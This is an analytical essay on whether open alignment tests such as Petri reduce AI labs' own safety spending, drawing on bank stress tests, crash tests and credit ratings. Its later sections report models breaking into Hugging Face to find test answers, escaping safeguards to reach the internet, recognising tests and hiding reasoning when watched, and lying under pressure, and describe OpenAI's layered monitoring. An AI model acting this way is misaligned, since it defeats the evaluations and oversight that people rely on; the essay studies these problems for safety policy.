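The longer record of partial disclosure is mildly encouraging. Barr credits the tests with helping large banks measure and manage their own risks better and raise their capital ratios from about 5% after the financial crisis to 12% or more. Total effort therefore rose while an outside test was in use, but the Fed required much of it. Until 2020, the Fed could stop a bank from paying shareholders if it thought the bank planned its capital badly, even if the bank's quantitative results were good. The law also requires the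 largest banks to run their own stress tests.

Some of that pressure has since eased. In 2020 the Fed gave up its power to object on those grounds and moved the review of banks' planning into ordinary supervision. The Risk.net article *DFAST monoculture is its own test* (DFAST is the Fed's stress test) notes that reforms left most banks with less need to produce stress-test figures from their own models. If those banks now do less modelling, the rule change may explain it better than the Fed's disclosures do. Til Schuermann, who helped design the tests, argues in *US Fed urged to curb reliance on its own stress-test models* that the Fed should make more use of banks' internal projections, which would give banks a reason to keep them good.

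Barr also cites the government's stress tests of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large mortgage companies, before the financial crisis. The tests became formulaic and missed the growing risks, with "dire consequences". The tests were as much at fault as the companies' own work, but the case shows how much harm can follow when regulators rely on an outdated test.

Labs currently have less reason than banks to tune their models to the test, because a good Petri score doesn't free up any money. That would change if a regulator, insurer or large customer required a certain score. But a lab can more easily rely on Petri alone, because nobody requires labs to maintain their own tests, as the law requires of large banks.

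The public also shares the losses in both industries. By the time the Fed and the Treasury finished the first stress test in 2009, taxpayers had put just under $190 billion into the 19 companies tested. Ten of them needed another $75 billion of capital in total, according to the test, and nine of those raised their share from private investors. The prospect of a taxpayer rescue weakens a bank's reason to look for risks that the official test misses.

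### A new crash test and the side it didn't measure

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, crash-tests and rates cars, and publishes its methods and results. By 2012 most new cars did well in its existing frontal test, which drives 40% of the car's front into a barrier that crumples. But a 2009 IIHS study had found that nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured people in the front seats of well-rated cars involved only the outer edge of the car's front.

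In August 2012 IIHS therefore introduced the small-overlap test. A car travelling at 40 miles per hour hits a rigid barrier with only the outer 25% of its front, on the driver's side. The barrier largely misses the beams that absorb the energy of an ordinary frontal crash, so the wheel and suspension can be pushed back towards the driver's feet. IIHS first tested 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars. Although their makers had large safety departments, only two cars were rated "good", the top rating. One was "acceptable", four were "marginal" and four were "poor".

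In response, some carmakers strengthened the frame around the driver, and some added structures near the edge of the car that absorb energy or push the car sideways off the barrier. By June 2016, according to IIHS, 13 manufacturers had made structural changes to 97 models, and nearly three quarters of those models then earned a good rating. IIHS later found that drivers of cars rated good were about 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor, so the redesigns probably improved safety as well as test scores.

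Then, in 2016, IIHS ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had all earned a good rating on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating there. The Buick Encore, Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 would have been acceptable, the Nissan Rogue and Subaru Forester marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4's cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the passenger door came open.

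Carmakers had strengthened the driver's side first and mostly left the passenger side as it was, which doesn't mean they had made passengers less safe. IIHS had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that meant improving more cars quickly, which made sense because every car on the road has a driver but many have no front passenger. It expected them to improve the passenger side later, and several hadn't. IIHS began rating passenger-side protection in 2017, and 10 of the first 13 midsize cars it rated earned a good rating. These were different cars from the seven SUVs, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much any model improved.

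Back-seat safety followed a similar pattern. When IIHS put a dummy behind the driver in an updated version of its older frontal test in 2022, only two of 15 small SUVs earned a good rating. Its researchers had found that in newer cars, people wearing seat belts were 46% more likely to suffer a fatal injury in the back than in the front. This was because carmakers had made the front safer with better airbags and seat belts but rarely added these improvements to the back, not because the back had become more dangerous.

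Carmakers don't publish what they spend on crash protection, but redesigning 97 models must have cost much more than leaving them alone. The small-overlap test therefore very probably raised total safety effort, with the increase concentrated on the driver's side. The test had several advantages. It measured something carmakers had largely neglected, so it replaced little of their existing work. Carmakers could learn from the results what was wrong, but they still had to do all the engineering themselves. Buyers could also see the results, because IIHS publishes its ratings and gives awards that manufacturers advertise.

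An open alignment test could have the same effect on faults that customers notice. After a bad published score for sycophancy, a lab might well spend more on reducing it. Its model might then push back against a manic user in conversations like the published scenarios, but encourage the same user halfway through a long coding session, the equivalent of the untested passenger's side. The lab would still have spent more than before, and the model would behave no worse in the coding session.

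The comparison with cars is too favorable to labs. A lab can train a model to pass an alignment test without making it any safer elsewhere, whereas a carmaker can pass a crash test only by building a car that protects a dummy in that crash, and the same physics applies on a real road. Car buyers also often ride in the cars they buy, so they have a stronger reason to care about ratings than a lab's customers have to care about harm to others. The insurers that fund IIHS also pay claims after crashes, which gives them a reason to keep finding what the old tests miss, but no comparable group of insurers funds Petri.

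### Investors and credit ratings

A credit rating is a company's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. The main agencies, such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's, charge the borrower or seller for the rating, so investors can usually read it for free. Many people blame the financial crisis of 2008 partly on investors who bought mortgage-backed securities because of their ratings and did too little analysis of their own. (A mortgage-backed security pays investors out of the repayments on thousands of home loans.)

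The ratings were often badly wrong. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating, triple-A, in 2006, according to a 2011 report by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up to find the causes of the crisis.

Sellers had also learned to design securities around the rating models. The agencies let them use the models in advance, so a bank could adjust a security until the lower-rated parts carried just enough of the risk for the rest to earn a triple-A. This is the kind of tuning that the Fed feared, and sellers did it on a large scale.

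Regulators gave buyers another reason to rely on ratings. Under American rules from 2001, a bank needed about $4 million of capital to hold $100 million of ordinary home loans, but only about $1.6 million to hold the same amount of triple-A securities backed by similar loans. A bank got no reward under these rules for doing its own analysis and deciding that the securities were riskier than their rating implied.

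Some of the evidence that buyers did less analysis comes from the firms that lost money. UBS, a Swiss bank, lost about $18.7 billion on American mortgage investments in 2007, and told its shareholders the following year that its risk managers had relied on triple-A ratings without examining the loans underneath. Financial supervisors from five countries compared large firms in March 2008 and found that those with smaller losses had tended to value complex securities themselves, while some of those with larger losses had depended on the ratings. These accounts are not conclusive, because a bank that has just lost billions may prefer to blame the ratings, and better-run banks probably did many other things differently.

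An investor who has looked into a security and thinks it riskier than its rating will demand a higher yield. In *Do Investors Rely Only on Ratings?* (2009), Manuel Adelino tested whether initial yields predicted later performance. Among securities rated below triple-A, those with higher initial yields later performed worse than others with the same rating, so their buyers seem to have known something that the ratings didn't show. Among those rated triple-A, initial yields didn't predict performance. Triple-A securities made up roughly four fifths of a typical subprime deal, so investors did the least independent analysis where most of the money was invested.

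He, Qian and Strahan found more scepticism among investors in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (2012). During the boom years of 2004 to 2006, investors demanded higher yields on securities from large sellers, which brought the agencies the most business and so might have received generous ratings. Those securities later lost more value than those from smaller sellers. Some investors evidently looked beyond the rating, although they still underestimated the losses.

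Neither paper shows how much analysis investors would have done if nobody had rated the securities. A small pension fund probably wouldn't have studied thousands of mortgages itself, and might have bought government bonds instead. If so, the rating's main effect was to attract buyers who couldn't judge what they were buying. Similarly, a company with no alignment expertise might release or adopt a model because it scored well on an open alignment test, without cutting any alignment work of its own.

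Investors also relied on ratings even though they stood to lose their own money, partly because the people who make investment decisions often don't bear the losses. At UBS the losses fell mainly on shareholders, while the traders who bought the securities had earned bonuses on the apparent profits. Making labs pay for the harm they cause would help, but it may not be enough if the people who decide how much to check don't expect to bear the cost.

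### Taking ratings out of the rules

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from the world's largest economies, responded in October 2010 with its *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (CRA stands for credit rating agency). It wanted regulators to remove ratings from laws and rules where they could find a suitable alternative. It also wanted banks and large investors to be able to judge credit risk themselves, though it expected less of small firms. It didn't propose to hide ratings or stop people from using them. In the United States, Congress had already told regulators that summer to take ratings out of their rules.

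Credit ratings proved hard to replace. When the FSB reviewed its members' progress in 2014, it found that some had moved faster than others and that the lack of good alternative measures was a large obstacle. Regulators can delete a rating from a rule fairly easily, but they still need some way to tell a safe bond from a risky one, and a firm that has never analysed credit needs time to learn how.

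The FSB's approach suggests that a lab could keep using an open test freely as long as regulators don't accept the score in place of the lab's own assessment. Labs are better placed to assess their models than most bond investors are to assess bonds, because labs build the models and employ people who understand them. Companies that buy access to a model, and insurers or government offices that have to approve one, are more like the investors of 2006. They can read a published score for free and may have nobody who can check it. If they rely on it too much, the effect won't appear in any lab's alignment budget.

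## What labs spend on alignment and whether open tests have changed it

A drop in a lab's own alignment budget would also be hard to see, because labs rarely publish that figure. Outsiders have to rely on partial figures, such as the size of the alignment team and the safety share, which is the fraction of the lab's research and development computing that goes to safety. An open test can move these two figures in opposite directions. A lab that runs Petri instead of paying people to write scenarios and read transcripts needs fewer staff but more computing power, so its alignment team would shrink while its safety share rose.

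| Measure | Public information | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for research | Safety took about 6% at Anthropic in one week of July 2026 | Work that relies on people, and work that helps safety and capabilities equally |
| Computing power for monitoring | About 20% on top of whatever OpenAI monitors | How much OpenAI monitors, and most research |
| Staff | In late 2026 Anthropic moved dozens of people to safety and security, and began moving over 100 more | How many people already worked there |
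| Money | Listed companies' total research spending | The part that goes to alignment |
| Published papers | Titles, topics and authors | Unpublished work, and what each paper cost |

### One week at Anthropic

The most useful of these figures comes from Anthropic. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, gives the company's own numbers and proposes that labs track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July went to safety work. That is close to the 5% that Gan assumed in modelling the race between three labs.

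Anthropic calls the estimate conservative. When computing advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. This choice could matter a lot, since training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Suppose another 3% of the computing served both purposes equally. The safety share would be 6% under Anthropic's rule, 7.5% if the company split the overlap evenly, and 9% if it counted all of it as safety.

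Press reports disagree about what a second number, 12%, measures. Soni, writing for Reuters, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describe it as the share of AI-conducted research that goes to safety. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, seems to have read it the same way, and gives a range of 6 to 12% "depending on the type of research being done". But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), 12% is the share of Anthropic's research computing that went to AI-driven research of any kind.

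On the first reading, the share of computing that goes to safety is twice as high in research done by AI as in Anthropic's research overall. On the second, AI-driven research used twice as much computing as all of the company's safety work. More outlets support the first reading, but they were all interpreting the same post, so their number is weak evidence. A report by EconoTimes gives the second some support. It says Anthropic discussed two possible ways to slow AI development, reserving computing for safety and limiting the share available to AI research agents. On the second reading, the 6% and the 12% would be the current values of those two quantities. On either reading, about 6% of Anthropic's research computing as a whole goes to safety, and the "6 to 12%" range is not a margin of error around that figure.

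A single week may also be unrepresentative. If a large training run raised all other computing by half while safety teams' use stayed the same, the safety share would drop from 6% to about 4.1% without anyone cutting safety work. Computing power is also a poor measure of research that depends mostly on people thinking. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation, according to Business Today.

Comparing labs would be harder still, because each could classify its work differently. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a common method. Each lab would log every job that runs on its chips, including who started it and what code and data it used. The lab would then sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. They would count a job as capability work if it had any positive effect on capabilities,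 even if it also improved safety. Dean and Larsen admit that the boundary is hard to define precisely.

The example used to illustrate the method is an imaginary lab that puts 64% of its computing into capability research, 4% into other research, 4% into automated checks for misuse, and the rest into serving customers or sitting idle. This lab could truthfully say that safety gets 4% of its computing (counting only the other research), 6% of its research computing, or 8% of its computing if it includes the misuse checks. If a lab switched between these definitions in the same year that it adopted Petri, anyone looking for crowding out could easily mistake the switch for an effect of the test.

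### Two figures of 20% from OpenAI

OpenAI has given a much larger figure, for the extra computing that safety monitoring requires. In August 2026 the company announced that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it uses, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* describes this in its headline as AI companies now devoting 20% of their resources to alignment. The article itself explains that the 20% is relative to the computing OpenAI uses for the inference it monitors (inference means running a model), not a share of its chips, budget or researchers, and that it varies a lot with the kind of work.

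The monitoring starts with cheap detectors that watch a model's internal activity as it produces each token, which is a word or part of one. Suspicious cases go to specialised AI agents and then, if necessary, to more capable ones. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, and whenever it tests such models with tools. It also monitors all use of Astra, a more powerful model.

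If monitored inference made up 30% of OpenAI's computing (an invented figure), the monitoring would add 6% to the company's total. That would be a lot of money, and it belongs in an alignment budget because it pays for checking that models behave as intended. But very little of it would go to finding out why models misbehave or how to train them better. A lab could therefore spend far more on alignment than it did a year earlier without giving its alignment researchers anything extra.

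In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team never came close to receiving the 20%.

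Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, alignment's guaranteed share of the company's computing would have shrunk, because the promise covered only a fifth of the computing secured by 2023. If OpenAI's computing had doubled every year, that fifth would be 2.5% of the 2026 total.

OpenAI broke up the team 17 months before Anthropic released Petri, so Petri's release could not have caused the breakup. Labs can fall short on alignment simply because they value the same chips more for other work, and anyone who blames a later cut on open tests has to rule out this explanation first.

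### Moving people

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the preceding months the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

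Anthropic had roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, more than double the number just months earlier, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026). A hundred people would be 4.3% of that workforce. The company has very probably grown since, which would make the share smaller. If the workforce had doubled again, the share would be 2.2%.

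How much this changes alignment work depends on how many people already worked on it and how many of the new people will work on alignment rather than security. The announcement gives neither number. Adding 100 people would double a staff of 100 but increase a staff of 600 by only a sixth. Mathur describes a large security effort in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and started to replace outside software with its own. This work makes models harder to steal but doesn't change how they behave.

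The postponement is also a kind of safety spending, though no alignment budget would include it. Mathur notes that the leading American labs are often only a few months apart, so six weeks is a long time. Investors didn't seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, because other news may have moved the price, but it fits the idea that labs have commercial reasons to spend on safety.

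### Money and published papers

Going public in the United States doesn't oblige a lab to reveal what it spends on alignment. American accounting rules require a company to report its total spending on research and development, but not to divide it by purpose. A listed lab can therefore combine the cost of an alignment researcher, a training run and a new coding product in a single line. These rules apply to Anthropic, which had filed a prospectus with the American securities regulator by 27 October 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*) and whose shares began trading in November. Even if a lab did reveal its alignment spending, the figure could rise simply because researchers' pay had gone up.

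Published papers are the easiest thing to count, and they show which problems labs write about, but they are a bad measure of spending. Suppose a lab publishes 20 safety papers out of 50 in one year and 25 out of 100 in the next. The safety share falls from 40% to 25%, even though the lab published five more safety papers. It may just have published more of its other research. Labs also don't publish all their work, and one paper may take an afternoon of computing while another takes ten people a year.

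Open tests also distort the number of alignment papers as a measure of spending. A researcher using Petri can run several models through a new set of scenarios and write up the results without first building any software. The number of papers could therefore rise while a lab cuts its alignment team.

### Which labs use open tests, and for what

Labs describe many of their safety tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic uses the open version of Petri alongside private tests. Its November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives results from an internal automated audit and, separately, from Petri, which also runs on other developers' models and so allows a comparison. Outsiders would have little reason to trust that comparison if only Anthropic could see the test, so the open test serves a purpose that the private audit can't.

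Elon Musk's lab, xAI, has relied more on open tests, including MASK, an honesty test from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. MASK uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief when it has a reason to. In its risk management framework of August 2025, xAI set itself the condition of deploying only models that lie in fewer than half of these cases. According to its model cards, Grok 4 lied in 43% of them and Grok 4.1, released that November, in 49%.

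xAI adopted somebody else's test, set an undemanding limit, and released a model that only just met it, which is roughly what people who worry about free-riding would expect. But it isn't clear that MASK replaced anything xAI would otherwise have done. Without MASK, xAI might have built its own honesty test, or it might have measured nothing, in which case outsiders wouldn't know that Grok 4.1 lied about half the time under pressure. The second seems at least as likely, given that xAI accepted a limit of 50%.

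OpenAI gets some of its outside checking from organisations rather than downloadable tests. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first outside groups to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. Assessors who bring their own tests can save a lab the same work that Petri does, so a lab could rely on them and build less itself even if every alignment test were secret.

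Both OpenAI and Anthropic had private alignment tests before Petri came out. In the summer of 2025 each company ran its own tests on the other's public models, and they published the results in August. System cards don't show whether either company has cut back since, because they list the tests a lab ran, not the ones it stopped maintaining or decided not to build. The same information is missing in the xAI case, and it would have to come from someone inside the company.

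### Budgets that rose for other reasons

Labs announced a lot of new safety work in the second half of 2026, when Petri had been available for about a year. The labs had reasons to spend more that were much stronger than any effect of open tests, so these announcements don't rule out that open tests reduce alignment budgets.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that in September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around safeguards to reach the internet without permission. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes what the company has changed since July. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, monitors them in most settings, and has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape from their sandboxes, the closed environments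 where it trains and tests them. It also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. We can't tell from these changes how OpenAI would have responded to the incidents if nobody had released Petri.

Suppose a lab spent $500 million on alignment in 2025, and the incidents of 2026 would have led it to spend $700 million without open tests. If open tests replaced $5 million of the lab's work, its budget would rise by 39%, to $695 million, and the worry that open tests reduce spending would still be correct. If the tests instead exposed problems that cost the lab $5 million to fix, its budget would rise by 41%, to $705 million. An outsider who knew only that the budget rose by about 40% couldn't tell which had happened.

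Anthropic's reassignment of staff is slightly different, since Amodei insisted that neither an incident at the company nor a credible concern about one had prompted it. But he also wrote that everything in AI was happening faster and that the field had entered a dangerous period. The reassignment could still have been a response to competitors' accidents and to the growing abilities of Anthropic's own models.

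The kinds of work the labs funded are more informative than the total they spent. Much of the new effort went into security, containment and live monitoring. Petri supplies none of these, so it couldn't have replaced them, and their growth is almost no evidence of whether it replaced anything else. Better evidence would come from the number of people who write and run alignment tests. If that number had stayed flat while every neighbouring team grew, it would be only a weak hint of crowding out, because a lab might reasonably think after a break-in that it needs security staff more than testers.

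Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when one lab publishes its safety methods and behaves responsibly, other labs do more safety work, because they adopt the methods and feel pressure to match the behaviour. His main evidence comes from recruitment. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so.

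This testimony comes from someone with an obvious stake in the theory, and a lab can become interested in a practice without spending money on it. Amodei also grants that competition can push labs to lower their standards. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that the effect depends on how much it costs a rival to match the practice. A rival has to hire alignment researchers to impress candidates who care about alignment research, but it can simply download Petri if candidates only ask whether it runs Petri.

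### How much work one test could replace

Even without spending records, we can put an upper limit on what a lab saves by not building a test. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab spends $500 million a year on alignment and that rebuilding an open test would cost it $5 million. If the lab would otherwise have built the test, and spends none of the savings on other alignment work, its alignment spending falls by 1%. If it would have built something cheaper, or spends part of the savings on repairing faults, the drop is smaller.

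The $5 million estimate covers ten engineers for a year at $500,000 each. It may be too low for a tool like Petri, which grew out of a year's work on automated auditors, but even at $15 million, an open test would save a lab at most 3% of its budget. Building a test is also mostly a one-off cost. From the second year onwards, an open test would save a lab only the cost of maintaining its own, perhaps $1 million a year, or 0.2% of its budget.

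The limit applies to one test at one large lab. Twenty open tests, each of which the lab would have built for $5 million, could displace up to $100 million, or 20% of the budget. If a small company with an alignment budget of $10 million a year planned to spend half of it on a test, a single free one could halve that budget. So direct substitution could be serious for such a company, even though a single test hardly matters to the largest labs.

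A test can lower spending by more than it cost to build if people draw the wrong conclusion from its results. In the one-lab model, a lab that took a pass as evidence that its risk was only half as large cut its spending by 23%. In a budget of $500 million, the same proportion would be about $116 million, or 23 times what the lab saved by not building the test. (A test that made the lab's other alignment work more productive could also reduce the budget by more than 1%, but that would be less worrying.)

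For a large lab, the saving on software is a smaller danger than the possibility that senior people turn down the alignment team's requests because the model already has good scores. It would be more useful to know whether this ever happens. Anthropic's and OpenAI's embedded evaluators may be able to find out, but nobody could learn it from a figure for computing power.

### Could a study find the effect?

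Researchers could try to measure the effect by comparing labs that adopt an open test with labs that don't. Suppose three labs adopt one and three don't, and all six report their safety share for the four quarters before adoption and the four after. The researchers calculate how much the average share changed in each group, then subtract one change from the other. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all six labs equally, such as a general rise in concern about AI. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

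What remains is partly noise, because a lab's safety share rises and falls as projects start and finish. Suppose the share typically differs from its usual 6% by 1.5 percentage points in any quarter, independently of other quarters and other labs. The uncertainty then builds up as follows.

- The variance of one quarter's reading is 1.5², or 2.25, so the variance of a four-quarter average is a quarter of that, about 0.56.
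- A lab's change from before to after involves two such averages, which makes 1.125.
- Averaging the change over three labs divides this by three, giving 0.375.
- The difference between the two groups involves two of these averages, for a total of 0.75.

The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the study's estimate, is the square root of 0.75, or 0.87 points. For the study to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual level of statistical significance, the effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, which is 2.4 points, or 40% of the safety share.

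Direct substitution in the example above would reduce the budget by 1%. If computing fell in proportion, the safety share would drop by 0.06 points, which is 40 times too small for the study to detect. Precision improves only with the square root of the amount of data, so detecting that drop would take about 1,600 times as many labs or quarters. If the study found no effect, it would rule out little besides a collapse in alignment work. It would probably miss even a cut as large as the one false reassurance causes in the one-lab model, which is 23%, or 1.4 points.

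The figure of 2.4 points is also too low, because it assumes the researchers know the size of the noise. They would have to estimate it from just six labs, which raises the smallest reliably detectable effect to about 3.3 points. Projects also often last longer than a quarter, so one quarter's deviation tends to carry over into the next. In the worst case, each lab's deviation would last the whole year, and four quarters of data would be no more informative than one. The standard error would then double to 1.73 points. Even if the researchers knew the size of the noise, the smallest effect they could reliably detect would be about 4.8 points, or four fifths of all the safety computing.

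More frequent reports, such as the fortnightly ones that Dean and Larsen propose, would average out odd weeks, but their benefit would be limited because they wouldn't add any labs or smooth over real changes of plan. They might also be too inaccurate to track safety research. Dean and Larsen designed their method to verify that a lab had slowed its capability research, for instance from 66% of its computing to 20%. They think strong auditing could limit the error to around 6% even if labs tried to cheat, which is accurate enough to detect such a large change. But if the 6% refers to a lab's total computing, the error is about as large as all the computing the lab uses for safety research.

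Comparing spending at labs that adopt an open test with spending at labs that don't would be misleading in several ways that more data can't fix. Labs choose whether to adopt a test, and those that care more about alignment may both adopt it sooner and increase their budgets faster. An open test can also affect labs that don't adopt it, because journalists and researchers can run it on their public models. If bad publicity makes those labs spend more, the comparison will wrongly suggest that adopting a test makes labs spend less. A lab may also use an open test without telling anyone.

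Petri would be especially hard to study. Anthropic, the most obvious adopter, had already been using similar tools for a year before the release, so that period isn't a true baseline. The four quarters after the release also include the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. If one lab that didn't adopt Petri responded to the incident by raising its safety share by 3 points in the last quarter, its average for the year would rise by 0.75 points and its group's average by 0.25 points, which is about four times the effect of direct substitution.

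Researchers could also compare problems within each lab instead of comparing labs. If someone releases an open test for sycophancy but not for sabotage, they could track how many hours each lab spends on the two. This gives more comparisons and removes the effect of differences between labs, but it can be badly misleading when staff move from one problem to the other. Suppose a lab has ten people on each problem and moves two from sycophancy to sabotage because the open test has freed them. Sycophancy now has eight people and sabotage has twelve, a gap of four, although the lab employs just as many people as before and may be using them better. Researchers would therefore also have to track where people move.

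It might be simpler to ask labs about their plans before a new open test comes out. An embedded evaluator could record which tests a lab intends to build over the next year, how many people will work on them, and how much they will cost. A year later, the evaluator could check which plans the lab had dropped, why, and what those people were doing instead. Labs change their plans for many reasons, and a lab that knew about the exercise might exaggerate its plans. But the record would come closer than any of the published figures to showing what the lab would have done without the open test.

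## How to release a test without lowering labs' own effort

People who release an alignment test can't wait years to see how labs respond, but they can influence the response. They decide what to publish, who will maintain the test and what labs must do in return. The first decision is what to publish, because published scenarios can't be taken back and become less useful with use.

### How tests wear out

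An alignment test is valid if a model that behaves well in the test also behaves well in real use. Training a model on the test's published scenarios can make the test invalid. Some labs may do this deliberately to get a better score, and others may do it by accident because they collect training data from the internet, where people post scenarios and the resulting conversations.

Training in response to a test can be legitimate. A lab that finds its model encouraging a manic user should train it to stop. Scenarios the lab has never seen can show whether the training worked. Suppose a model fails 40% of the published scenarios and 40% of a fresh set of the same kind, and after more training it fails only 5% of the published ones. If it now fails 10% of the fresh ones, most of the improvement is real. If it still fails 35% of them, most of the improvement is limited to the published scenarios,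 which are no longer a good measure of how the model behaves in others.

A test's validity is therefore a common-pool resource, even though its code is a public good. Suppose five labs use the same test. A lab that trains on the test's scenarios gains $4 million from good publicity but reduces the test's value to every lab, including itself, by $3 million. Each lab is $1 million better off if it trains on them, whatever the others do. But if all five do, each gains at most $4 million and loses $15 million.

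Models can also spoil a test by recognising it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real conversations of some kind, recognises half of all tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it does. The test will show misbehaviour in only 5% of conversations. If the next model recognises 80% of tests, the figure will fall to 2%, and the lab may spend less on the problem even though the new model misbehaves just as often in real conversations.

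A recognition rate of one half is realistic. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe. The source is a summary for a general audience, and a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it, but the possibility makes a good score much harder to interpret.

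The second version of Petri shows how much a maintainer can do to keep models from recognizing a test. Rewriting the old seeds reduced the rate at which Claude models said they were in a test by 21.7%, and the classifier that rejects implausible moves reduced it by 37.2%. Together they produced the 47.3% drop mentioned earlier. Anthropic distinguishes between two kinds of clue. A maintainer can remove clues that come from careless staging, such as a user who acts strangely or bait that is too obvious. Other clues are part of what the scenario tests. For example, a model may suspect a test because it has unusual authority and conflicting goals, but removing those features would leave nothing to measure.

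Petri's figures also include only the suspicions that models put into words. Anthropic expects unspoken suspicion to fall too but has no firm evidence of how much. The changes also caused some models to miss the bait, because it now appeared later and among more mundane material. This lowered their scores for taking drastic action without being asked. A lower score can therefore reflect either a better model or a weaker test, and someone has to read the transcripts to tell which.

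Models may even look for the answers themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of hacking skills. OpenAI's explanation, recounted in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, is that the models concluded Hugging Face might host the solutions and broke in to look for them. METR, which investigated, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Keeping scenarios off public websites may not be enough if the models under test can break into private ones.

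### Publishing the method but not the scenarios

Whoever releases a test can publish all of it, or publish only the software, the scoring rules and a few sample scenarios and keep the other scenarios private. The table uses invented figures to compare the two options over three years by how much of each lab's own work the test replaces, in millions of dollars. The fully open test loses half its value each year. The held-out scenarios are worth less at first, because labs can't run them whenever they like, but they lose only a tenth of their value each year.

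| Release | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything open | 30 | 15 | 7.5 | 52.5 |
| Open method, held-out scenarios | 20 | 18 | 16.2 | 54.2 |

The totals are too close to show which version is better. They would be about equal if the open test kept 53% of its value each year instead of 50%, or if labs discounted later benefits by 10% a year. The held-out version's cumulative total only overtakes the open one's in the third year, but the gap then grows quickly, because in the fourth year the held-out version is worth 14.6 and the open one 3.75. Full openness therefore suits a test for models that will come out within months, while held-out scenarios are better for a test that has to work for years.

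The totals also depend on labs noticing that a test is wearing out. In the one-lab model, the lab with $1 billion to lose accepts a 5% risk. If it cuts its spending by $30 million because of the open test and never reconsiders, its risk rises to 7.8% by the third year. If it makes the same mistake with the held-out test, its risk rises only to 5.4%. The totals therefore understate the value of slow wear, which gives a lab that relies on the test more time to find out that the test is failing.

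Held-out scenarios also give a lab more reason to keep its alignment team. The lab can't train on scenarios it has never seen, so to raise its score it has to find the underlying fault in its model, which probably means writing its own scenarios.

But holding scenarios back is more work for the maintainer, who has to run the test for every lab, protect the scenarios and write replacements. The scenarios can also leak during testing, since a lab that runs a model on its own computers can usually record the auditor's messages. The maintainer needs the lab to agree to delete those records, or has to retire each scenario after one round. Labs also get slower feedback, and they can't tell from a score alone what to fix.

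Secrecy can also hide mistakes in the test. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes that developers publish evaluations in enough detail for anyone to reproduce the results, which would expose a faulty judge or an absurd scenario. A maintainer can get part of this benefit by publishing each batch of scenarios when retiring it. Labs can then study their failures, and outsiders can check whether the scoring was fair. If the maintainer publishes a digital fingerprint of the batch beforehand, outsiders can also confirm that nobody changed it later.

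A maintainer can check whether a released test has become less reliable by running new scenarios alongside the old ones, but this takes many scenarios. Suppose a model fails 5% of the old scenarios and 15% of equally difficult new ones. With 50 of each, the gap is only 1.7 times its standard error, so chance could plausibly explain it. With 200 of each, the gap is 3.4 times its standard error and very unlikely to be due to chance.

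### Who maintains the test

Fresh scenarios need a maintainer with money and staff. Each kind of maintainer affects labs differently.

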